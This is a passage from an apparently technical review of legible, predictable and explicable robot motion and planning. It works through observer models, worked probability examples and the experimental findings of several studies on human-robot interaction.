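Miura and Zilberstein use the negative of the same distance as the reward in an OAMDP, where actions can fail. With two goals, the distance is √2 × (1 − belief in the true goal). In their maze, one step south raises the observer's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.62, so the reward rises from −0.71 to −0.54. The discount factor γ works much like f(t), because it gives the observer's early beliefs more weight than her later ones.

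Their blocks problem has two possible goals, ARMS and RAMS, and the true goal is ARMS. Each action counts as one step, and when the robot tries to put a block down, the block falls onto the table one time in ten. Taking S off its stack is the efficient first move, but it is also a good first move for RAMS. The most legible policy begins by stacking R on A. From there RAMS takes more steps to finish than ARMS, so an observer who expects efficiency starts to think ARMS is more likely. This makes the robot's plan longer, as going sideways did.

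### Legible plans from ordinary planners

These planners were built specifically to produce legible plans. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2021) use existing planning software instead.

Their method has three steps:

1. An existing planner produces up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal.
2. The program translates each plan into the observer's model and works out what she would believe after every action. For each possible goal, it divides the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions so far. The closer this ratio is to 1, the more likely the goal.
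3. It averages how close her beliefs are to the truth over the course of each plan, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the best result.

The translation matters when the robot knows something the observer does not. In their example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot judges legibility by her map but travels in the real building, so its most legible route takes it over obstacles she cannot see.

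Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine kinds of problem, with ten problems of each kind and four possible goals per problem. The results below are for six of the nine kinds, when the observer sees every action. Both figures are multiples of the value for the optimal plan.

| Problem | Legibility, no length penalty | Plan length, no length penalty | Legibility, small length penalty | Plan length, small length penalty |
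|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid navigation | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gain in legibility from a longer plan varies widely. In the campus problems, plans 10% longer scored 32% higher, while in grid navigation, plans 35% longer scored only 3% higher. The plans for blocks and logistics became so long because the robot could repeat loops of actions that favoured its goal, much as MacNally and colleagues' robot could keep moving the A. A small length penalty removed most of the excess in logistics and kept a useful part of the gain. The intrusion-detection problems show no gain when the observer sees everything, although Persiani and Hellström write that they could always increase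 legibility by accepting a longer plan.

They also simulated observers who miss part of what happens. When they hid 80% of the actions and their details, the gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. The gain on a new task would be hard to predict. No people took part, and the gains are ratios of an abstract score, so a gain of 3.08 does not mean that the observer is three times as sure.

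### Conveying something other than a goal

Since a type in an OAMDP can be any fixed fact about the agent, the same reward can make facts other than the agent's goal legible. Suppose block R has an unusual shape and the observer doubts the robot can handle it. Miura and Zilberstein represent this with a capable type, for which picking up R costs 1, and an incapable type, for which it costs 3. The most legible policy for a capable robot is to pick up R straight away and put it down again. This does not advance the task, but a robot that struggled with R would be unlikely to do it.

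The fact can also concern the agent's surroundings. In a variant of the crosswalk example, the car knows that the pedestrian is too far from the crosswalk to be in its way, but an observer does not. The most legible car now speeds up, which would be pointless if the pedestrian were close, since the car would probably have to stop for her anyway. The legible car braked in the original example, so whether a driving style is legible depends on which of the observer's hypotheses would make it inefficient.

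*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with systems in which a person and a robot control a movement together. The robot has no goal of its own and has to guess what the person wants. Its motion shows the user which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes over shows how confident it is. This makes the robot's belief legible, so the user can tell when that belief is wrong.

### What the observer can see

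Early exaggeration is useless if the observer is looking the other way. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), studied a robot waiter heading for one of two tables. They replaced the time weight f(t) with a measure of how well a particular diner can see the robot:

visibility = max(1 − angle / 60°, 0)

Visibility depends on the angle between the direction she is facing and the direction of the robot. It is 1 straight in front of her, 0.5 at 30 degrees to the side, and 0 from 60 degrees outwards. The new score is the average over the trip of visibility multiplied by the probability of the true goal, so a good path has to be both informative and in view. Taylor and colleagues also assume that she knows where the robot started and where it is now, but not how it got there. Her belief already depended only on the robot's position in Dragan and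 Srinivasa's formula, because the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal and cancels out.

In an online study, 300 people watched videos of a robot from the seats of five diners at one table and moved a slider to show where they thought it was going. For diners who could see only part of the room, viewers guessed correctly for longer when the robot took a path planned for that diner. For the diner with the worst view, the path planned for her was visible 43% of the time, compared with 25% for the usual kind of legible path to her table. But a path planned for one diner worked less well for her neighbours, and how much worse depended on what each of them could see of the room, not just on how close they sat to her. The videos kept each diner's gaze fixed, whereas a real customer can turn her head.

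Lepers and colleagues use mazes in which each cell is either fully visible to the observer or completely hidden. In one maze, the agent goes to a visible cell near its goal and returns to it several times before finishing the trip. The observer also learns when the agent leaves that cell and does not appear in the next visible one, because she can then rule out the route through that next cell and become more confident about the true goal. The agent does not go back and forth when it is already close to the goal.

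Two papers study legibility in conditions closer to those of ordinary public spaces. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) presents a planning method for several observers with limited views, which can make a path either easy or hard to read. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies attention. Earlier studies assumed that people watch the robot closely, but a pedestrian in a station may be texting or carrying bags. Participants had to get past an oncoming robot in a hallway, and distraction changed how the robot's legible motion affected them. A planner that tracks only where people are facing would miss this, since a person can face the robot without paying attention to it.

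## How the two differ from each other and from predictability

A robot that swings wide of one object to show that it is heading for another is legible, but few people would expect it to move that way. Dragan and colleagues built their 2013 paper around this conflict. They contrasted legibility with predictability and did not use the word "explicability". Researchers use "predictability" in several ways.

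### What "predictable" means

In the robotics papers, motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal (for example, which object it is reaching for) would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she expects the lowest-cost path, and they score the actual movement as exp(−C), where C is its cost.

Planning researchers would call this explicability, or something close to it. If the observer has a single model of the agent and expects it to be noisily rational, explicability also ranks complete behaviours by their cost in that model. The main difference is that work on explicability mostly deals with observers whose model differs from the robot's, as with the robot whose arm sticks out. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that work on motion usually assumes that the robot and the observer share a model, since a preference for short paths is a reasonable guess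 for both.

Predictable motion is not always legible, although many roboticists assumed before 2013 that it would be. Dragan and Srinivasa trace the assumption's appeal to cases where an observer would expect the movement for one goal and no other goal would explain it, so she can work out the goal at once. When several goals would explain a movement, it can be predictable or legible without being both. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the page, but their friends would not expect such careful handwriting in their diaries.

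In planning, predictability usually concerns the part of the behaviour that the observer has not seen yet. Zhang and colleagues measured it with pairs of labels, one for the task an action serves and one for the task that comes next. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, gave a more exact definition. The observer knows the goal and has seen the first t actions of a plan. The plan's t-predictability is the probability that she correctly infers all the remaining actions:

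P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here a₁ to a_T are the actions, S is the starting state and G is the goal. At t = 0 the observer has to guess the whole plan, which is predictability in the 2013 sense.

From t = 1 onwards, the best plan can be quite different. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, a robot has to visit five targets in any order. The shortest route starts with target 5 and probably continues to target 4, but that leaves several good ways to visit 1, 2 and 3. If the robot starts with target 1, the obvious continuation is 2, 3, 4, 5. The observer may find the first move odd, but she can then guess the rest.

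A plan with an odd start can still be highly t-predictable, because the cost of the actions the observer has already seen cancels out. For a noisy-rational observer, t-predictability is exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions), divided by the sum of the same expression over every possible way of finishing. Suppose β is 1 and the robot can finish in three ways after starting with target 5, with lengths of 10, 10.5 and 11. The observer gives the shortest a probability of 0.51. If the lengths after starting with target 1 are 12, 15 and 15, she gives the shortest 0.91, even though the robot has further to go.

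Fisac and colleagues tested their planner online by having participants watch a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predict the order of the rest. The 200 participants left after exclusions predicted the order better when the robot had planned for t-predictability than when it took the shortest route. The model's calculated chance of a correct prediction correlated at 0.87 with how often people were right. The researchers had picked layouts where the calculated gains were large, so the benefit in a typical layout is probably smaller.

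Guessing a whole plan makes less sense when actions have partly random effects. In *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024) have the observer guess only the next action or the next state. She picks whichever looks most likely, breaking ties at random. At each step, the agent's reward is minus the probability that she guesses wrong, so over a whole trip it tries to minimise the expected number of wrong guesses.

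Suppose a robot has to cross an open room to a point 5 cells to the right and 5 cells up, and the observer expects it to take a shortest route. There are 252 such routes, each 10 moves long. They are all equally explicable, and equally predictable in the 2013 sense. But as long as the robot still has to go both right and up, the observer has only an even chance of guessing its next move.

- If it climbs in a staircase pattern, it keeps her guessing for 9 moves, and she is wrong 4.5 times on average.
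- If it goes straight up one wall and then along the next, only the first 5 moves are uncertain, and she is wrong 2.5 times.
- If it takes a corridor that starts in the other direction and is 12 moves long, its first move surprises her. After that move, going on and turning back would both take 11 more moves, so she has an even chance of guessing the next one. She then makes no more mistakes, for an average of 1.5.

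The corridor is the most predictable of the three routes by this measure, but the least explicable because it is 2 moves longer than necessary.

### One word for both properties

Other roboticists use "legibility" to cover both properties. In *Towards Legible Robot Navigation* (2013), Lichtenthäler and Kirsch defined a robot as legible if a person can infer its next actions, goals and intentions, and if it also behaves as she expects. They cite nine earlier papers as using the word consistently with this definition, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa treat the definition as an exception.

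The choice of definition affects the advice on how a robot should move. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch conclude that it should drive as straight as possible towards its goal. In one of their studies, people watched simulated videos in which a person was about to cross a robot's path. The standard navigation software sometimes made the robot curve, spin or crash into the person, and viewers rated these movements as less legible than driving straight and slowing down. In another study, participants steered a real robot. The strategy that emerged was to drive straight at the goal and stop only if the robot and the person seemed likely to meet.

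Lichtenthäler and Kirsch acknowledge that this contradicts the finding that a sweeping arm movement conveys a goal better than a direct one. They suggest that driving near people may differ from reaching for objects, which is possible, but the evidence does not settle it. A robot that spins on the spot is neither doing what people expect nor showing where it is going, so we cannot tell from low ratings for spinning which failure people minded. The combined definition also gives no guidance when the two properties conflict. If two tables stand close together, people expect the robot to drive straight at one of them, but that path does not show which table it is heading for. Swerving to one side would show this but would be unexpected, so neither path fully satisfies the definition.

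They also recommend that a robot behave the same way in similar situations. Dragan, in her 2015 doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, calls this consistency and separates it from both predictability and legibility. A robot is consistent if its path changes only slightly when an object is moved slightly. It can be consistent without taking an observer into account, so its path may still not be what she expects. She might come to expect it after watching the robot for a while.

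### Three ways to draw the line

Dragan and Srinivasa separate legibility from predictability by the direction of the observer's inference. With legibility, the observer infers the goal from the action, while with predictability, as defined in 2013, she already knows the goal and infers the action. Explicability, as planning researchers first defined it, also goes from goal to action, because the observer works out what the agent should do and compares that with what it does.

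In Fisac and colleagues' version, t-predictability, the observer infers further actions from a goal and some actions, so it fits neither direction. They illustrate how it differs from legibility with a household robot that picks up a knife while cooking with you. Legibility lets you infer that the robot is going to slice vegetables, and t-predictability lets you infer the order in which it will slice them. A legible robot has to convey whatever goal it has, but a t-predictable robot can choose an order that is easy to convey.

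The contrast in direction also weakens when the observer holds several models of the agent. In the Bayesian account by Sreedharan and colleagues, the observer updates all her models after seeing the behaviour, and explicability and legibility are both scored from the result. Both therefore involve reasoning from actions back to models.

Sreedharan and colleagues offer another contrast that still holds after this change. An explicable agent takes the observer's beliefs (her model) as they are and chooses behaviour that suits them. They call this model-following. A legible agent tries to change her beliefs. They call this model-communication, a term that also covers explaining something to her in words.

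They find predictability harder to classify. At any moment, a predictable agent does what the observer thinks most likely, which is model-following. But it may have acted earlier to shape what she expects. The robot that starts with target 1 communicates with its first move and then follows her expectations.

Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people who work with the same robot for a long time will get used to its quirks, so it will have less need to be explicable. They do not expect the need for legibility or predictability to decline in the same way. Someone who understands a robot perfectly may still not know whether it is fetching coffee or mail today, or which of two equally good routes it will take.

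Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the properties by whether the observer knows the goal. In the work they survey, she takes the goal as known in studies of explicability and predictability, and is unsure of it in studies of legibility. This is a good guide to the older papers, but it describes how researchers set up their problems more than the properties themselves. The observer may be wrong about the goal she takes as known, for instance if the robot is doing something else and achieves the expected goal along the way. Sreedharan and colleagues also define all three properties for an observer who is unsure of the goal. Predictability is then harder to achieve, because she may know exactly how the robot would fetch coffee and how it would fetch mail, and still be unable to guess its next move.

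They argue that earlier researchers kept explicability and legibility apart by making assumptions that ruled out one or the other. If the observer has only one model of the agent, the agent has no goal left to reveal. If she assigns zero probability to the unknown-agent hypothesis, nothing the agent does can be inexplicable.

### Why scores rise and fall

An observer who has seen only the start of a robot's route may change her mind as she sees more. Suppose the robot has ten routes to its goal, two that take 4 steps and eight that take 6. Each step has a cost of 1, β is 2, and the unknown-agent hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, so explicability starts at 0.90. Eight of the ten routes begin with a left turn, but only one of those eight takes 4 steps.

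The robot's left turn has a probability of 0.80 for an agent acting at random but only 0.53 under the observer's own model. The turn is therefore slightly suspicious, and explicability drops to 0.86. Explicability then rises to 0.98 if the robot takes the short route, or falls to 0.43 if it takes one of the long ones.

Chakraborti and colleagues give two further reasons why a score can go up and down. The observer may be an imperfect planner who sees the point of an action only later, or she may revise her model of the agent as she watches. Legibility can change direction simply because a robot has to pass close to the wrong goal on its way to the right one, so the observer's belief in the right goal falls before it recovers.

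Whether predictability also goes up and down, as they say, depends on the definition. By the rules of probability, t-predictability equals the probability of the whole plan divided by the probability of the prefix. The prefix's probability cannot rise as the prefix gets longer, so an observer who applies these rules consistently never becomes less likely to guess the rest of a given plan as she sees more of it. Her chance of guessing only the *next* action, as in the work of Lepers and colleagues, does go up and down. It is high in a corridor and falls when the robot comes out into an open room.

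### Four routes through an office

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the three properties with the office robot that may be fetching coffee, mail or something the observer has not thought of. Here the observer is the floor manager, and the robot is in fact delivering coffee. It can move down, left or right but cannot visit the same cell twice. Sreedharan and colleagues compare four ways in which it might set off:

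- P1 is a good start for either delivery.
- P2 is a good start for coffee but a poor one for mail.
- P3 is an equally poor start for both, and it leads into a corridor.
- P4 is an extremely roundabout start for coffee and rules out mail altogether.

The probabilities below are made up to fit these descriptions, which give no numbers. Coffee and mail each have a prior of 0.45, and the unknown-agent hypothesis has 0.1. For the closed-world observer, coffee and mail each have a prior of 0.5.

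| Route | Probability if coffee | Probability if mail | Probability if random | Explicability | Belief in coffee, open-world observer | Belief in coffee, closed-world observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| P2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| P3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| P4 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

P1 is explicable but not legible, and P2 is both. A robot loses almost no explicability by choosing P2 over P1, so the two properties do not have to conflict.

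P3 scores badly on both explicability and legibility but is highly predictable. Once the robot enters the corridor, the manager expects it to keep going down it whichever delivery it is making. She can therefore guess what it will do next without knowing why it is there. By contrast, she can account for P1 but cannot tell which delivery route it will become.

P4 is legible only to a closed-world observer. She becomes certain that the goal is coffee because mail is impossible and she has no other hypothesis, whereas an open-world observer concludes that something else is going on.

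### The experiment with 432 people

The routes show that the properties differ in theory. Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people's judgments separate legibility from predictability in the 2013 sense. They recruited 432 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch videos of a character reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a simulated point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was out of the picture so that viewers could not follow the gaze.

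Each character reached for the right-hand object in two ways. The formulas scored the direct reach as more predictable and the reach that swung out to the right as more legible. For HERB, the direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while the swinging reach scored 0.42 and 0.67. The researchers kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both videos.

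Some participants judged predictability. They saw the character before it moved, knew which object it would take, and drew the path they expected. Then they watched each video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched what they had imagined. Other participants judged legibility by watching one video without knowing the goal, stopping it as soon as they thought they knew, and naming the object.

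Both results went in the predicted direction. People rated the direct reach an average of 0.8 points closer to what they expected (F(1, 310) = 21.88, p < .001). F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them.

Wrong guesses scored 0, and right guesses scored more the earlier they came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the swinging reach and 5.73 for the direct reach (p = .019), while random guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5. But in both parts of the experiment, the type of reach explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

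This supports the modest claim that Dragan and Srinivasa set out to show, which is that two movements exist for the same task, one more predictable and the other more legible. They tested a single scene, chosen because it was ambiguous, so we can't infer from the experiment how often the conflict arises in ordinary tasks. Different people gave the ratings and the guesses, so no individual both found the swinging reach less expected and understood it sooner.

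Dragan and Srinivasa write that the predictability result held for both the point robot (p < .001) and the human character, but the p-value printed for the human is 0.28, which would normally mean the experiment found no clear difference. A misplaced decimal point is a plausible explanation. Elsewhere in the same article, they call a difference significant but print p = 0.45 beside a test statistic, t(57) = 2.43, that corresponds to about 0.02 before any correction for multiple comparisons. The result holds for both characters if the figure for the human should be 0.028, but is clear only for the point robot if 0.28 is right.

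HERB was an exception. People found its swinging reach at least as expected as its direct one, although it had scored lower on the formula. Their drawings help to explain why. Most people drew a straight line for the point robot and the human, but for HERB some did and others drew something closer to the swinging reach.

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five new people, none with a technical background, how they expected HERB to reach for the object and why. All five described a different movement or gave a different reason:

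- One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- One also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- One thought it could move only one joint at a time, so its path would be two straight lines that met on the right.
- One thought its hand was better suited to grasping the bottle from above.
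- One thought it would push against the other object to help it get a grip.

The formula assumed that everyone expects the most direct path, but not everyone expected it from HERB. A designer therefore cannot make a robot more or less predictable just by changing the length of its path. Someone who expects HERB to keep its large hand clear of the other object will find the swinging reach normal and the direct one puzzling. This does not refute the distinction between legibility and predictability, which is about what a particular observer expects and infers.

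HERB's swinging reach still helped people identify the goal sooner. The improvement was smaller for the human's reach. People usually guessed its goal correctly but waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes them less confident.

The distinction seems to matter somewhat less when people and robots work side by side. A study of physical collaboration in Dragan's thesis compared legible and predictable motion with purely functional motion, which reaches the goal and avoids collisions but ignores the observer. Legible motion worked best and functional motion worst. Predictable motion was closer to legible than to functional motion in performance, so most of the benefit came from considering the observer's expectations at all.

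## When legible behaviour becomes inexplicable

The swinging reaches in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment were only a little less efficient than the direct ones. A planner that searches for the most legible movement may choose a much wider swing, because its model of the observer doesn't penalise one. But a person who sees a robot set off in completely the wrong direction may decide that it has broken down or is doing something she hasn't thought of, and then she won't understand the movement or learn the goal from it.

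### Effort already spent

The problem begins with Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for the observer's belief. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and the robot is heading for A. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives

P(A | path so far) / P(B | path so far) = [P(A) / P(B)] × exp([V_A(S) − V_A(Q)] − [V_B(S) − V_B(Q)])

As before, S is the start, Q is the robot's current position, and V_A(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to A. The first bracket in the exponent is the robot's progress towards A, which is how much lower that cost is from Q than from S. The second bracket is its progress towards B. The cost of the path so far, C(S→Q), cancels because it is the same for both goals.

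If a robot drove three laps of the room and returned to its starting point, this observer would believe exactly what she believed before it moved. If it then drove towards A, the laps would not make her any less confident that A was its goal.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved a similar result about goal recognition, in which a program watches an agent and works out where it is going. Their example is an airport surveillance system that tries to identify which gate a passenger is heading for. The passenger may cross the terminal several times to buy a newspaper and a coffee. The program can rank the gates in the same order whether it knows the whole route or only where the passenger came in and where the passenger is now, so the system does not need to track the passenger continuously. For a planner that is trying to be legible, this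 means that detours the robot has already taken do not affect how the observer ranks its possible goals.

With some formulas for inferring an agent's goal, the probability of a goal rises even as the agent's behaviour becomes more wasteful and odd. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) applies a widely used formula by Ramírez and Geffner to an agent that heads efficiently for one of three goals and then keeps looping back to the same square. In one version, the formula gives that goal a probability of 0.42 on the agent's first visit to the square, 0.47 on the second and 0.48 by the tenth. The rise is a side effect of how the formula turns costs into probabilities. With a plain exponential, like the one in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, the probability is 0.48 on every visit.

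### Exaggeration without limit

If detours carry no penalty, an optimiser can keep making them longer. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, in some scenes with two goals, the optimiser can make the path "arbitrarily unpredictable".

Their proof uses a cost based on the square of the robot's speed, under which V_G(Q) grows with the square of the distance from Q to the goal. To see what this does, take the earlier scene with A at (3, 4), B at (−3, 4) and the start at (0, 0), and let V be half the squared distance. When the robot is at (x, y),

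progress towards A − progress towards B = ½[(x + 3)² − (x − 3)²] = 6x

The robot's forward position, y, makes no difference. Each unit it moves to the right adds 6 to the exponent, however far right it already is. The observer's belief in A approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the optimiser can always raise the score by pushing the path further right. In the general proof, the direction of improvement at every point on the path runs from the wrong goal towards the correct one. The improvement falls to zero only at infinity, where the cost of the path is also infinite.

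The result depends on the cost and on the scene. If cost is distance travelled, the observer's belief in A cannot rise above 0.998, because A and B are 6 units apart and the robot can never be more than 6 units closer to one than to the other. Even so, she never counts a detour against the robot. If it went 100 units to the right, when A was only 5 units from the start, she would still give A a probability of 0.998. A third goal on the far right would also limit the exaggeration, since a robot that swung too wide would seem to be heading there.

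Planners that choose actions rather than movements can run away in the same way, as Persiani and Hellström's did with its loops of actions. Their simulated observer does account for effort already spent, but through a ratio (the lowest cost of reaching a goal, divided by the lowest cost given the actions so far). Wasted effort lowers this ratio less for a distant goal than for a near one, a quirk that Masters and Sardina found in a related formula. Suppose one goal costs 5 to reach and another costs 10, and the agent goes round a pointless loop that costs 10. The ratio falls from 1 to 5/15, or 0.33, for the nearer goal, but only to 10/20, or 0.5, for the more distant one. The loop therefore makes the distant goal look more likely, so an agent whose true goal is the distant one can gain from a loop that achieves nothing.

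### Explicability as a ceiling

Sreedharan and colleagues trace these "extremely circuitous routes" to the assumption that the observer gives the unknown-agent hypothesis, M₀, a probability of zero. Even if a route is very unlikely for an agent heading for A, this observer has to believe that A is the goal if the route is even less likely for B. This is why the most roundabout of the office robot's four routes was legible only to a closed-world observer.

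An exact relation between explicability and legibility follows from the definitions. For a path τ, let

- a = P(τ | A) × P(A)
- b = P(τ | B) × P(B)
- u = P(τ | M₀) × P(M₀)

By Bayes' rule, an open-world observer's belief in each hypothesis is its share of the total, a + b + u. A closed-world observer has no u. So

- explicability = (a + b) / (a + b + u)
- closed-world legibility = a / (a + b)
- open-world legibility = a / (a + b + u)

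Multiplying the first two lines gives the third:

**open-world legibility = explicability × closed-world legibility**

The probability the observer gives A is the probability that one of her own models is right, times the probability of A given that one of them is. This holds for any number of goals, as long as the two observers agree on the likelihoods and on the goals' relative probabilities.

Closed-world legibility cannot be more than 1, so open-world legibility cannot exceed explicability. If a path has an explicability of 0.3, the observer's belief in the true goal is at most 0.3, even if the path rules out every other goal she had in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues state this as a property of their account: "Inexplicable plans are also illegible." The converse is false, since a path that suits coffee and mail equally well is explicable but not legible.

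The product formula holds at each moment of a movement, but not for scores averaged over the whole movement, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The ceiling still holds for averaged scores if both averages weight the moments in the same way.

### How large a detour pays

Suppose an observer gives A and B a prior of 0.45 each and M₀ a prior of 0.10. The true goal is A, and the robot can choose from three paths. The figures are invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which a longer detour is less likely under either goal but distinguishes the two more sharply.

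| Path | Probability if A | Probability if B | Probability if M₀ | Explicability | Closed-world legibility | Open-world legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.986 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Mild detour | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Extreme detour | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.476 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

The mild detour is worthwhile because it raises the observer's belief in A from 0.49 to 0.80 and lowers explicability by only 0.03. The extreme detour is 100 times as likely for a robot heading for A as for one heading for B, and a closed-world observer considers only that comparison. But the detour is also five times as likely for an agent acting at random as for one heading for A. The open-world observer therefore gives M₀ a probability of 0.52, and her belief in A is slightly lower than if the robot had gone straight there.

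A robot can therefore convey its intent more clearly by departing somewhat from what the observer expects, but departing too far makes its intent less clear. The best amount of departure depends on how readily she suspects that she has misunderstood the robot. The next table shows open-world legibility for the same three paths as the prior on M₀ changes, with the rest of the probability split equally between A and B.

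| Prior on M₀ | Direct | Mild detour | Extreme detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | **0.99** |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.83 | **0.90** |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.82** | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | **0.80** | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | **0.59** | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | **0.33** | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The extreme detour is best only if the prior is below about 0.02. The mild detour is best between that value and about 0.76, above which the robot should go straight. A little doubt is therefore enough to rule out the extreme detour, but the mild one remains worthwhile for all but the most suspicious observers.

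The same trade-off appears if the robot can choose a detour of any size. Suppose that A and B start out equally likely, and that a detour which wastes w units of effort for an agent heading for A would waste 4w for one heading for B. For a noisy-rational observer with a rationality parameter of 1, the belief in A is then

1 / (1 + e^(−3w) + k e^w)

Here k is the weight of M₀ relative to A when the robot takes the most efficient path. As the detour grows, the term for B, e^(−3w), shrinks and the term for M₀, k e^w, grows. Belief in A is highest when w = ¼ ln(3/k). If k is 0.1, the best detour wastes 0.85 units and brings belief in A to 0.76. If k is 0.01, the best detour wastes 1.43 units and brings it to 0.95. Each tenfold reduction in k adds about 0.58 units to the best detour. If k is zero, a longer detour is always better, so there is no best one. When k is above zero, too long a detour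 can leave belief in A lower than going straight would. With k at 0.01, a detour of 5 units brings it to 0.40, compared with 0.50 for going straight.

Masters and Sardina propose a different remedy, in which the observer trusts wasteful behaviour less as evidence of the agent's goal. Their formula lowers the rationality parameter as the agent's behaviour becomes inefficient for every goal. When the agent keeps looping back to the same square, the probability of the goal it seemed to be heading for drops from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, when the three goals are almost equally likely.

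Extreme detours fail under this rule too. An observer who follows Masters and Sardina's formula can't tell which goal is the right one, whereas an observer with an unknown-agent hypothesis starts to think that none of them is. Asking people whether the robot might be heading for something else can help show which account is more accurate.

### "Neither coffee nor mail"

Sreedharan and colleagues examined this question in their third user study, with people recruited online. Each participant saw an office robot make the first part of a journey and had to guess its goal. Participants read that coffee and mail were possible goals and that the robot might have other tasks. The robot could go forwards, left or right but never backwards, so once it had gone far enough to the right, it could no longer reach the mail. A closed-world observer would take such a path as strong evidence that the robot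 was fetching coffee.

One group saw the robot take this detour, and another saw it take an expected route to the coffee. The researchers collected 34 responses for each path. They excluded responses from people who had not understood that the robot could not revisit a square, as well as two that seemed to come from the same person.

- Of the 30 people left who saw the detour, 27 answered that the robot was after neither the coffee nor the mail.
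- Of the 31 left who saw the expected route, 28 correctly answered that it was after the coffee.

A difference this large is clearly not due to chance, but its cause is hard to identify. Besides mentioning other tasks, the researchers had added a plant and a trash bin to the map, one in the direction of each path. Someone who answered "neither" may have thought the robot was going to empty the bin, in which case the detour made sense to her. The study did not ask how surprising the paths were, so we cannot tell this kind of answer from real bafflement.

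Sreedharan and colleagues added the objects and the instruction to make the observer unsure of her own knowledge, and they reasonably argue that real workplaces are cluttered in the same way. The study shows that a path which is legible by the closed-world formula can fail completely when people have grounds for doubt. Measuring how much people doubt without prompting would have required a third group who saw the same detour without the extra objects or the mention of other tasks.

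Sreedharan and colleagues also conclude, more strongly, that in such settings a robot can't achieve legibility by sacrificing explicability. Their own definitions do not support this. Under those definitions, the mild detour in the example above is slightly less explicable but much more legible. The study compared only an expected route and an extreme detour, so it could not have detected such a gain. Their practical advice, to choose from fairly explicable plans those that help reveal the goal, is consistent with both the definitions and the data.

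### Putting a limit on exaggeration

Dragan and Srinivasa had met the same problem seven years earlier and dealt with it more directly. They let the optimiser raise legibility only while the cost of the path stays within a limit:

C(path) ≤ limit

They call the set of paths within this limit a trust region, because it is where they trust their model of the observer. Once the path reaches the limit, the optimiser removes the part of each change that would raise the cost, and corrects any overshoot. The limit applies to the cost of the whole path, so it brings back the quantity that had cancelled out of the observer's beliefs.

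To find out whether people need such a limit, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of a point robot moving to one of two goals. One showed the most efficient path, and the other six showed the most legible path within limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They expected legibility to rise and then fall as the path became too strange.

Of the 320 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 297 gave usable responses. Each person watched one video, slowed to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. The scoring was the same as in the earlier experiment.

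As predicted, the size of the limit had a clear effect on the scores (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < .001). It explained about 20% of the variation, compared with about 2% for the type of reach in the earlier experiment. Every path with a limit of 20 or more scored higher than the most efficient path, and the average score was highest at 40. Contrary to the prediction, scores levelled off after 40 but did not fall significantly, even at 320.

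The scores seemed to obscure a difference in when people answered. With the wider limits, people tended to answer near the beginning or wait until the robot had almost arrived, and they rarely stopped the video in between.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people on three of the paths: the most efficient one and those with limits of 40 and 320. This time everyone saw the first half of the movement. They named the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither goal.

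Confidence, which counted against people who guessed wrong, was highest for the limit of 40 (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = .03). The comparison reported in the article for this path has an implausible printed p-value of 0.45. A standard correction for comparing three groups would give about 0.045, so the result is probably significant, but only just.

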